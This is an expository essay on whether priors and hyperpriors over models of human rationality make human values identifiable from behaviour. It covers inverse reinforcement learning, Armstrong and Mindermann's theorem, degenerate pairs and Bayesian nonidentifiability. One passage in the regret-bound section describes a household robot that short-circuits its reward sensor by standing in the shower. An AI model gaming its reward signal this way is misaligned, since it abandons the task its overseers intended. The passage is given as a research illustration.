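# Priors over models of human rationality: whether they make human values identifiable or only move the assumptions up a level

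## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

A prior over models of human rationality assigns probabilities to the different ways people might turn what they want into what they do, including the mistakes they might make. Anyone who tries to infer what people want from their behaviour needs such a prior or an equivalent assumption. People forget things, put things off and act on false beliefs, so the same action may come from a strong wish pursued badly or a weak one pursued well. A common proposal in machine learning is to spread probability over many models of human error and use the data to decide among them. If that prior looks arbitrary, one can also assign probabilities to the possible priors. It is an open question whether this makes human values recoverable from behaviour or only moves the assumptions up a level.

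The values inferred from a person's behaviour can depend on which errors the model allows for. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, considered Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper, rests for eight and writes it on the last. They fixed the effort of writing at 1 and estimated how much she valued having the paper done, under two assumptions about how she chooses. The first was that Alice chooses optimally apart from some random noise. An optimal person would write the paper at once or never, since waiting gains her nothing, so after six days of rest the calculation gave high confidence that Alice valued the paper at less than the effort. When she then wrote it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because only very noisy choice could now explain the whole sequence. The second assumption was that Alice might also discount hyperbolically, which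 means giving too much weight to whatever is immediate and so repeatedly postponing a task she cares about. Under this assumption, the same behaviour never led to high confidence that she was indifferent to the paper.

### Rewards, policies and rationality models

A *reward function* represents what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* specifies what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. A *rationality model* is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, with all the person's errors and biases included. Armstrong and Mindermann call this function a planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the starting point for most of the later debate. If $p$ is the rationality model, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy, then $p(R)=\pi$.

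A rationality model has to specify what a person would do under different rewards, including ones she does not have. A model of Alice as a hyperbolic discounter, for example, specifies what she would do if she longed to finish the paper and if she hated the thought of it. The crudest model is full rationality, in which she always takes the best action. The most common in practice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its value. A large constant makes the best option nearly certain to be chosen, and zero makes all options equally likely.

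A *compatible pair* is a rationality model and a reward function that together produce exactly the observed policy. A *degenerate pair* is a compatible pair produced by a recipe that works for any policy, without considering the person. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. For example, an observer of Alice might start with a 70 per cent probability that she is a procrastinator and 30 per cent that she is fully rational. If the observer is unsure of those figures and also gives some weight to the reverse, 30 and 70, the weights on these two priors form a *hyperprior*. A prior built in such layers is *hierarchical*. *Misspecification* occurs when the true rationality model is outside the set the observer considers, as it was when Steinhardt and Evans treated a procrastinating Alice as optimal with noise.

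### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a program starts with a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much of the reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes the other way, from observed behaviour to the reward function behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000 and show that econometricians had arrived at nearly the same mathematics when they estimated consumers' preferences from sequences of choices. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. In its Bayesian form, which Steinhardt and Evans use, the method starts with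 a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by how probable each observed action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ would be if the person had that reward:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The last factor, the probability of an action given what the person wants, implicitly includes the rationality model. Computing it requires an assumption about how the person acts on their wants.

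A program that only has to do as well as people could copy them without inferring what they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a model of human error becomes indispensable once a system is supposed to do better. Such a system needs the error model to decide which parts of human behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces all their behaviour, including their mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans mention a laptop user who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. A program could predict the resets very well by assuming that the user enjoys them, and it would then have no reason to help.

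To isolate the difficulty, Christiano supposes that a program has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The program must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and regards it as wide open. He grants that people behave nearly rationally in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, and that a simple error model is about right there, but he does not expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that writing a model of human imperfection would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

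How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted, one referee objected that researchers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone who is already good at a task, and that existing methods do this well enough even when they miss the true reward. That is fair for imitation, because a wrong reward that reproduces the right behaviour does little harm as long as the system keeps reproducing it. The harm comes when the system uses the reward to depart from what people do, which is the use Christiano has in mind.

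### Three kinds of unidentifiability

A reward function is *unidentifiable* when no amount of data of the kind considered would determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish three causes: the scale of the reward is a matter of convention, the observer has seen too few environments, or the observer does not know how rational the person is. They take the first two from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

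The first ambiguity is scale. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change a rational person's best action. Amin and Singh give the example of four situations with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which describe the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh also include in this category the reward function that gives every situation the same reward. It makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann consider rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't change the order of a person's preferences.

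That verdict holds for a perfectly rational person but needs care for a noisy one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people travel, points out that a change in the scale of the reward can be offset by a matching change in the scale of the noise. Someone who wants a thing twice as much but chooses twice as noisily behaves exactly as before. So even in this most harmless kind of ambiguity, behaviour alone can't separate how strongly someone wants a thing from how well they choose. The review adds that a constant bonus is harmless only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If it isn't, a bonus for every step gives the person a reason to prolong the episode.

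The trouble with too few environments is that a single setting may never force the choice that would tell two rewards apart. A mouse that always turns left in one maze may be after the cheese on the left or may dislike the bright light on the right. The general form of this ambiguity is known. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,T(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

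where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the person discounts the next step. The person receives a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel along every route, so the ranking of routes does not change and neither does the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that, with the dynamics, the discount factor and the form of rationality all given, this is the whole of the ambiguity that one expert's behaviour leaves.

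Observing the subject in new environments removes this ambiguity. Rewards that differ by such a bonus predict the same behaviour in the old maze but different behaviour once the walls have moved. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of situations and actions needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments. Their results assume that the subject behaves optimally in every environment.

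Without that assumption, the third kind of ambiguity appears, and observing the mouse in more mazes may not resolve it. A policy, as defined above, covers every situation, and the situation can include the layout of the maze. Someone who knows the whole policy therefore already knows what the mouse would do in every possible maze. If the mouse is also known to be optimal, this determines its reward up to the choice of units, which affects no decision. If its rationality is unknown, many different rationality models can reproduce the same behaviour in all mazes, each with a different reward. So of the three ambiguities, only the one due to unknown rationality still matters when the policy is fully known.

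The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a small example of an agent whose entire program is known. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch again, and so on. Three descriptions fit every press it will ever make. One is that it wants the first button pressed and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Another is that it wants the second button pressed and the switch frees it, like release from tiresome social obligations. The third is that it is fully rational throughout and the switch changes what it enjoys.

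### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem puts the point in general form. It has two halves:

- For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a rationality model $p$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.
- For every rationality model $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

To prove the first half, we can take any policy and any reward function, and define a rationality model that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given. This is a legitimate rationality model, since the definition asks only for a function from reward functions to policies. It returns the chosen policy when given the chosen reward function, so the model and the reward function form a compatible pair. For the second half, if a model can produce a policy, then it does so for some reward function, and that reward function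 is the one we need. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

The inference still fails if we exclude functions that ignore their input, on the grounds that they are not models of rationality. For the unwanted reward function $R$, we can define a model that returns the observed policy for $R$ and the fully rational policy for every other reward. This model responds to its input in almost every case, and it still makes $R$ compatible with the behaviour. Excluding it as contrived would mean choosing rationality models by a standard of plausibility that did not come from the observations.

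The second half of the theorem applies to models that people use in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a maximum-entropy model, the 
version of Boltzmann rationality usual in this field, can rationalise any policy that gives every action some chance. Rawat and Rust do this by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If someone works with probability 0.3 and rests with probability 0.7, the rewards are $\log 0.3 \approx -1.20$ for work and $\log 0.7 \approx -0.36$ for rest. A Boltzmann chooser with constant 1 takes exponentials of these, which gives 0.3 and 0.7 again. Because this method fits any such policy perfectly, the fit is no evidence that the person is Boltzmann-rational or that the reward is theirs.

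### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that exist for every policy. An example with two situations and two actions shows how they work. Alice's deadline is either far or near, and she can either work or rest. Her policy is to rest while the deadline is far and to work when it is near. A reward function is then a column of four numbers, and the table lists four reward functions.

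| Situation and action | Alice's choice? | Zero reward | Reward for following the policy | Negative of that reward | Reward for work on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, work | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Far, rest | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Near, work | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Near, rest | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *indifferent* model returns the policy "rest when far, work when near" for every reward function. Paired with the zero reward, it describes Alice as wanting nothing but still following that policy.

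The *greedy* model picks the action with the highest reward in each situation. It can be paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Alice does and 0 to anything else. When the deadline is far, rest has a reward of 1 and work has 0, so the model picks rest. When the deadline is near, the rewards are reversed and it picks work. Under this interpretation, Alice makes no mistakes and wants only to do exactly what she does.

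The *anti-greedy* model picks the action with the lowest reward. Suppose we pair it with the negative of the previous reward. When the deadline is far, work has a reward of 0 and rest has −1, so the model picks rest. When the deadline is near, work has −1, so the model picks work. On this account, Alice always makes the wrong choice.

The last construction is a special case of one that works for any pair of rationality model and reward. For a rationality model $p$, define its negative by $-p(R)=p(-R)$, so that the negative model treats every reward as if it were the opposite. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so negating both the model and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. In December 2020 Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP (2020), asked the researcher Rohin Shah how anyone could distinguish a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from a person who does exactly the worst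 thing by the opposite set. Shah agreed that this is a real problem without additional assumptions.

The double negative also applies to the pair that most people would accept for Alice. In the table's last column she wants to get on with the paper, and in a plausible model she rests whenever the deadline is far and takes the better action once it is near. The negative of that pair, in which she wants the paper left alone and picks the worse action when the deadline is near, predicts exactly the same behaviour.

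These descriptions imply different ways to help Alice. If she has zero reward, any intervention is as good as any other. If she wants only to follow her policy, she is best left as she is, and a helpful program would copy her. The anti-greedy Alice falls short of her best by one unit at every step, so the program should make her do the opposite each time, working early and resting at the end. Only on the last column's reward would it help her to work both early and late. The degenerate pairs are meant to be absurd, and most of these conclusions will seem so, but that judgement comes from the reader. (The three degenerate pairs are also short to describe once the policy is known, which is a problem for a preference for simple explanations.) Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not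 learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which favour one compatible pair over another and cannot be derived from behaviour.

### What the ambiguity costs a system that acts

A program that merely studied Alice could report that several explanations fit and leave it there. One that acts for her has to do something, and it would like a course of action that turns out tolerably whichever explanation is right. A theorem about malfunctioning reward sensors limits how far that is possible. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that observe a reward which may differ from the true one. They measure performance by *regret*, the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of what it would have collected had it known the facts. Write $\rho$ for the acting system's policy, to keep it apart from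 the human's. As Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over to the human case, it is

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\rho',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho',R)$$

Whatever policy the system follows, it does at least half as badly on some reward function as the worst policy could do on any reward function.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the system acts for $t$ steps. The mirror image of $R$ is $1-R$, so a course of action that collects $G$ in total under $R$ collects $t-G$ under the mirror image. The proof uses the $R$ with the widest gap between the best possible total $M$ and the worst possible total $m$. If $R$ is true, the system's regret is $M-G$. If the mirror image is true, the best possible total is $t-m$, and the regret is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, the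 largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The system cannot find out which reward is true, because a sensor fault can be mirrored along with the reward, which makes all the system's observations the same in both cases.

If the total reward over ten steps can range from 0 to 10, a system that collects 7 has a regret of 3 if it was right about the reward and 7 if the mirror image is true. It can hedge by collecting 5, which gives a regret of 5 either way. The two regrets always add up to 10, so it cannot get both below 5.

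Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that has found that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reading. Staying in the shower is a bad choice if that reading is false, and baking cakes instead is a bad choice if the cake readings are false and the shower really is splendid. Nothing in the robot's experience favours either hypothesis. In the human case, the rationality model plays the role of the faulty sensor. It links what the person wants to what the system can observe, and it can be reversed along with the reward. One NeurIPS referee thought the correspondence so close that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem was just Everitt's in another setting, and advised them to give it less emphasis. This objection is about credit and does not affect the bound.

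Caution is no substitute for knowledge of the person, because doing nothing is also a policy and the bound covers it. If the system picks any one compatible pair and optimises that pair's reward, it cannot rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible. But the bound describes the worst case among all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously, and doesn't show how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since they had allowed every possible kind of corruption and so cut all connection between the observed reward and the true one. They take it as a reason to state the connection precisely. If a system has reason to think Alice is far more likely to be a procrastinator than a perfect self-saboteur, it could accept a terrible outcome in the second case for the sake of a good one in the first, but it needs probabilities to make that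 trade-off.

### The likelihood of a policy

The Bayesian formula for inverse reinforcement learning asks how probable the observed behaviour would be if the person had a given reward function. When the rationality model is unknown, one has to average over the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann write the result for a whole policy as

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

where the sum runs over all rationality models and $P(p)$ is the prior probability of each. The formula treats the model as independent of the reward. In their set-up a rationality model and a reward function fix the policy completely, so $P(\pi \mid R,p)$ is 1 if $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of Alice's policy, given that she has some reward, is therefore the total prior probability of all the rationality models that would lead from that reward to that policy.

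Suppose that the only candidates are the greedy model, with prior probability $q$, and the anti-greedy model, with prior probability $1-q$. The probability that Alice behaves as she does is then $q$ given the reward for following her policy, and $1-q$ given the negative of that reward. The same behaviour favours the first reward by nine to one if $q$ is 0.9, and the second by nine to one if $q$ is 0.1. Without a value for $q$, neither probability can be calculated, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by saying that the likelihood is undefined without $P(p)$. They regard this as a probabilistic version of Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

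Someone therefore has to supply $P(p)$. A designer can write it down directly, or put a hyperprior over several candidates and use Alice's behaviour to update their weights. Either way, the calculation returns a probability distribution over reward functions. It is still unclear how much of that result comes from Alice's behaviour and how much was in $P(p)$ before anyone observed her, and so whether supplying $P(p)$ solves the problem or restates it.

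## What a prior does when the data cannot decide, and what a hyperprior adds

Bayes' rule shows exactly how much of the result comes from Alice's behaviour and how much from the prior. Take two pairs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each consisting of a rationality model and a reward function, and let $D$ be any record of what she does. Once the observer has seen the record, the odds between the pairs are

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}\times\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

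If both pairs produce the same policy, they give every possible record the same probability. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the odds stay at their prior value. This holds for any number of observations, even if the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation. Someone who starts at nine to one in favour of "Alice wants the paper finished and puts it off" over the negative of that pair will still be at nine to one after seeing all the data.

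Evidence usually overcomes the prior. Suppose two observers disagree about two hypotheses that predict different behaviour. One starts at nine to one in favour of the first hypothesis and the other at nine to one against it. They then watch Alice for ten days, and what she does each day is twice as probable under the second hypothesis. The evidence multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by $2^{10}=1024$, so both observers now give it a probability above 99 per cent. Statisticians say the data have swamped the prior. If the hypotheses instead predicted the same behaviour, each day would multiply the odds by 1, and the observers would disagree as much after ten days as before.

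Pairs that predict almost the same behaviour are a problem in practice too. If one pair gives some daily action a probability of 0.50 and the other gives it 0.51, the data will eventually separate them, but it takes about 11,000 observations, on average, to bring prior odds of nine to one against the correct pair to even.

The probability of a single pair can still change, which is easy to mistake for learning about that pair. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) gives an example with three hypotheses, which assign a signal probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3. If the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, seeing the signal changes them to 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and not seeing it changes them to 0.43, 0.46 and 0.11. The second hypothesis's probability changes in both cases but stays four times the third's, so the observer has learned only how probable the first hypothesis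 is compared with the other two together. San Martín and González recommend merging those two, since there is no point in calculating separate probabilities for them. For Alice, that would mean replacing all the compatible pairs with the policy they produce and giving up on inferring the reward.

### The unidentified part keeps its prior

Statisticians have studied this situation for decades in what they call nonidentified models. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, divides the unknowns into a part $\phi$, which fixes the probabilities of all possible data, and a part $\lambda$, which makes no further difference to them. If we write the prior as $P(\phi)\,P(\lambda\mid\phi)$, Bayes' rule gives

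$$P(\phi,\lambda\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid\phi)\,P(\phi)\,P(\lambda\mid\phi)$$

Summing over $\lambda$ removes the last factor, which adds up to 1, and leaves the posterior for $\phi$. Dividing the joint posterior by the posterior for $\phi$ then gives

$$P(\lambda\mid\phi,D)=P(\lambda\mid\phi)$$

The right-hand side is the *conditional prior*, the probabilities the observer gave to $\lambda$ for each possible value of $\phi$ before seeing the data. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) states the result in a form that also covers models with infinitely many parameters. It cites Joseph Kadane's 1974 observation that identification is a property of the likelihood, and so is the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians.

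In the inference of human values, $\phi$ is the policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ says which compatible pair produced it. Since a pair determines its policy, the posterior for a pair is

$$P(p,R\mid D)=P(\pi\mid D)\,P(p,R\mid\pi),\qquad \pi=p(R)$$

Watching Alice improves the first factor until the observer knows her policy. The second factor, the conditional prior, never changes. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the corresponding limit for a broad class of statistical models. In that limit, the data only identify the set of parameter values that fit, and the prior determines the probabilities within that set.

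San Martín and González describe a medical case with the same structure. Doctors use a test on a population in which a share $\omega$ is ill, and they have no better test to check it against. The test is positive for a share $\alpha$ of ill people and negative for a share $\beta$ of healthy people, so the overall share of positive results is

$$\alpha\,\omega+(1-\beta)(1-\omega)$$

The results reveal only this one number, however many people take the test. If 26 per cent test positive, then 26 per cent may be ill and the test perfect, or 20 per cent may be ill and the test right nine times in ten. It is also possible that 80 per cent are ill and the test is wrong nine times in ten, which corresponds to the anti-greedy Alice. San Martín and González consider the assumption that $\alpha+\beta>1$, which means that the test is better than guessing. This rules out the test that is usually wrong,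 but the other two possibilities remain.

### Averaging out a hyperprior

A hyperprior seems to offer a way around this, because data can favour one prior over another even when they can't favour one pair over another. Suppose two pairs both produce Alice's policy, one in which she is rational and wants X, and one in which she is anti-rational and wants the opposite. Prior 1 splits the policy's probability between them 0.8 to 0.2, and prior 2 splits it 0.3 to 0.7. An observer who weights the two priors equally gives the rational Alice a probability of 0.55.

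If both priors predict the policy equally well, observing it leaves their weights at 0.5, and 0.55 stays 0.55 whatever the observer sees.

Suppose prior 1 gave the policy a probability of 0.9 in advance and prior 2 only 0.3. They can differ because each prior also gives some probability to pairs that produce other policies. After observing the policy, the observer raises the weight of prior 1 from 0.5 to $0.45/(0.45+0.15)=0.75$. The probability of the rational Alice becomes $0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.3=0.675$. Her behaviour now seems to reveal something about what she wants. The table shows the probabilities before anyone observed her.

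| Hypothesis | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants X | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.405 |
| Anti-rational, wants the opposite | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.195 |
| All pairs that produce other policies | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.400 |

The right-hand column is an ordinary prior over pairs. An observer who knew only this column, and not priors 1 and 2, would rule out the bottom row after learning the policy and calculate $0.405/0.600=0.675$, a conditional probability that the prior had already determined.

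Prior 1's better prediction also does not support its division between the two Alices. Suppose we swap the divisions, so that prior 1 has 0.3 to 0.7 and prior 2 has 0.8 to 0.2, but keep their probabilities for the policy at 0.9 and 0.3. Both priors predict Alice's behaviour exactly as well as before, but the probability that she is rational and wants X is now 0.425. The prior that predicts better gains weight, and so does its division between the two Alices, however that division was chosen.

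Statisticians agree on the arithmetic but differ on whether to call such a change learning. Florens and Simoni say that data can be "marginally informative" about an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to an identified one. San Martín and González insist that the observer has updated only the identified quantity, and that users of such an estimate need to be told so. If there are good grounds for thinking that people with this policy usually want X, then 0.675 is a sensible estimate, but those grounds have to come from something other than the policy.

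Adding more levels does not change the result. With priors $P_k$, several sets of weights $w_{k\mid m}$ for them, and a weight $v_m$ on each set, the probability of a pair $h$ is

$$P(h)=\sum_m v_m\sum_k w_{k\mid m}\,P_k(h)$$

This is again one number for each pair. A tower with any finite number of levels reduces to a single prior in the same way, and Bayes' rule gives the same posterior from either. Suppose that Alice's observer begins to doubt the equal weights and splits her confidence evenly between them and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights then average 0.7 and 0.3. If both priors predict the policy equally well, the result rises from 0.55 to 0.65. As long as priors 1 and 2 are the only ones at the bottom level, the result stays between 0.3 and 0.8 whatever the weights or the data, because it is always a weighted average of those two figures.

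Leonard Savage made this objection to probabilities of probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and credited it to Max Woodbury. Averaging over the second level gives a single probability, which is what the second level was supposed to replace. Savage added that a second level seems to lead to an endless hierarchy, which is hard to interpret. I. J. Good, who did much to develop hierarchical methods, was more favourable. He thought that probabilities become vaguer at each higher level but that the vagueness also matters less. That is often true when data bear on the levels below. But in the Alice example, changing the weights at the top moved the answer from 0.55 to 0.65, and no later observation will reduce that difference.

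Gustafson works through a real case in which data appear to support an assumption that they can't test. In an HIV survey of 787 people, 699 tests were negative, 52 were positive and 36 had no result. If the people with missing results resembled the rest, about 7 per cent of the sample had HIV. If they didn't, the figure could be anything from 6.6 to 11.2 per cent. Gustafson gave a weight of 0.5 each to a prior that assumes they resembled the rest and a prior that allows them to differ in any way. The data raised the weight on the first prior to 0.789, although the survey contains no information about the HIV status of the 36.

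The increase occurs because the prior that let the missing people differ also gave a low probability to a survey with so few missing results. As the survey grows, the factor by which the evidence favours resemblance approaches $1/(6m(1-m))$, where $m$ is the share of missing results. This factor is never less than 2/3, so an observer who starts with equal weights ends up with at least 0.4 on resemblance, even if it is false. Gustafson also describes models in which the weights never change.

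### What pooling across people can teach

Hierarchical priors are popular because they let an observer use data about many people to interpret a little data about one. Suppose a firm pays typists to copy a text accurately, and they want the money. Past typists' error rates average 4 per cent and fit a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 48. A new typist gets 2 of her first 10 words wrong. Her record alone suggests 20 per cent, but using the population distribution as the prior gives an estimate of $(2+2)/(50+10)$, or about 6.7 per cent. If she comes from the same population, this estimate will usually predict her error rate over the next thousand words much better.

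The same approach works for any feature of human error that affects behavior. For example, Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice, optimal choice with noise and hyperbolic discounting, that lead to different patterns of work before a deadline. Records of many students could show how common each pattern is, and so how much weight each model should get for a new student. Pooling data across tasks could show whether people who put off papers also put off saving money. A designer who fixed the error rate by guesswork would miss these gains.

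Florens and Simoni give the condition under which an observer can learn how characteristics are distributed in a population. The people in the data have characteristics $\beta$, whose distribution is described by a parameter $\gamma$, and the data depend on $\gamma$ only through $\beta$. The observer can then learn $\gamma$ if and only if it is a function of $\beta$, meaning that anyone who knew every individual's characteristics could work it out. Florens and Simoni show that this can happen without any special assumption in models with infinitely many parameters. With finitely many, it happens only if the prior concentrates all its probability on particular values, and they call such identification completely artificial.

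When the question is human values, the data show only each person's policy. Knowing every typist's policy would be enough to work out how common each policy is, but not how common each reward is, unless the conditional prior already tied each policy to a single reward. Suppose that all the typists want to type wrong words and that all of them act against their wishes. Their rates of wrong words would be the same, and so would the estimate of 6.7 per cent for the newcomer. The firm's records therefore fit both accounts equally well, however many typists it employs. Treating the rate of wrong words as a rate of mistakes relied on the assumption that the typists want the money.

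### Whether a proper posterior is enough

Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". His reason was that a *proper* prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, always yields a proper posterior, which anyone can use to make predictions and decisions. San Martín and González quote Lindley's sentence as famous and criticise it. Under the broadest definition in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, a model is identified if its posterior is proper.

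With a prior, a system that has to act for Alice can choose an action even when the data cannot decide what she wants. Suppose pursuing X is worth 1 to her if she wants it and −1 if she wants the opposite. If the prior probability that she wants X is 0.55, pursuing it has an expected value of 0.10, so the system should go ahead. If the probability is 0.45, the expected value is −0.10, and the system should do the reverse. This small change in the prior reverses the choice, and nothing Alice does later can show which prior was right.

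An example based on one of Florens and Simoni's models shows how definite such answers can look. Suppose that a man spends 10 hours a week more than average on his phone, and that this excess is the sum of a part he wants and a part due to weak will. Three observers all use normal distributions centred on zero for the two parts, but with different variances:

| Variance of the part he wants | Variance of the weak will | Estimate of the part he wants | Standard deviation |
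|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 50 | 50 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 | 90 | 1 hour | 3 hours |

Each estimate is the 10 hours multiplied by the first variance's share of the total. All three posteriors are proper, and more weeks of phone records would not narrow any of them if the two parts stay constant. The variances add up to 100 in every row, so before seeing the excess, all three observers agreed on how probable each possible value was. A hyperprior over the three priors would therefore not settle this dispute.

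Whether the posterior for an unidentified quantity is proper also depends on the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reports that the joint posterior is proper if and only if the posterior of the identified part and the conditional prior of the rest are both proper. If an observer of the phone user tried to avoid taking sides by treating all real numbers as equally likely for both parts of the sum, there would be no usable answer, because the sum would be known to be 10 but every division of it would remain equally likely over an infinite range.

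Even a very confident proper prior does not identify anything. San Martín and González consider data that vary around the absolute value of an unknown number $a$, so that $a$ and $-a$ always predict the same thing. If the prior puts 99 per cent of each pair's probability on the positive number, so does the posterior, however much data there are. The data identify $a$ only if the prior gives negative numbers a probability of exactly zero, a kind of restriction that San Martín and González call dogmatic. Likewise, an observer can give the anti-rational Alice any prior probability above zero, however small, and behaviour will never rule her out.

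Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts Lindley's point that a proper prior always permits an analysis, but adds that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the data leave the probabilities of some quantities exactly unchanged. This distinction seems right. Lindley was correct that the calculation works and that a decision-maker can use its output, but it doesn't follow that the observer has found out what the person wants.

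A prior is more useful when it contains real knowledge. Gustafson measures this in the HIV example by an estimator's root-mean-square error over many possible surveys. When the missing people resemble the rest in half of the surveys, the mixed prior reduces this error by 16 per cent compared with the prior that always lets them differ. When they never do, it increases the error by 12 per cent. In an identified model, these differences would disappear as data accumulated because both estimators' errors would go to zero, but this model is not identified, so the error stays above zero however large the survey.

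Someone who doubted the mixed prior for HIV surveys could check it by tracing some of the missing people and testing them, but nobody can use behaviour to check how often people are anti-rational. San Martín and González conclude that, for quantities with a substantive meaning, a Bayesian analysis without identifiability provides only "illusory solutions". That is too strong if the conditional prior rests on good independent evidence, but it fairly describes a system that reports a reward as learned from behaviour when its value came from the conditional prior.

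### Reporting the range over all priors

One remedy is to publish the conditional prior with the answer. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, recommend this because, in large samples, the usual Bayesian intervals leave out some values that the data permit. The phone user is an extreme case. The observer in the top row would report with 95 per cent probability that he wants between 3 and 15 of the extra hours, although every division of the 10 hours fits the records equally well.

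Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have the same difficulty. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) points out that when the distribution of the random influences on people's choices is also unknown, the data narrow their utilities to a set of values rather than a single value. It proposes drawing conclusions about the whole set.

*Robust Bayesian analysis* uses many priors and measures how much the conclusions vary among them. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, apply it to the part of the prior that data cannot revise. In their procedure, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes it, the analyst chooses one prior for the identified quantities, updates it as usual, and combines it with every possible conditional prior for the rest. This produces a set of posteriors,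 and the analyst reports the range of their estimates. Giacomini and Kitagawa show that, as the sample grows, the range of posterior means approaches the range of values that the data permit, provided that those values form a convex set, one without gaps.

How useful the robust analysis is depends on the width of the range. In the HIV survey, the range would run from 6.6 to 11.2 per cent, apart from sampling error, and a health ministry could plan with that. For Alice, the probability that she wants X would run from 0 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that the range is just as wide for any other statement about her reward, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour under some rationality model. The robust analysis accurately reflects how little her behaviour establishes, but it gives a program meant to help her no basis for choosing what to do.

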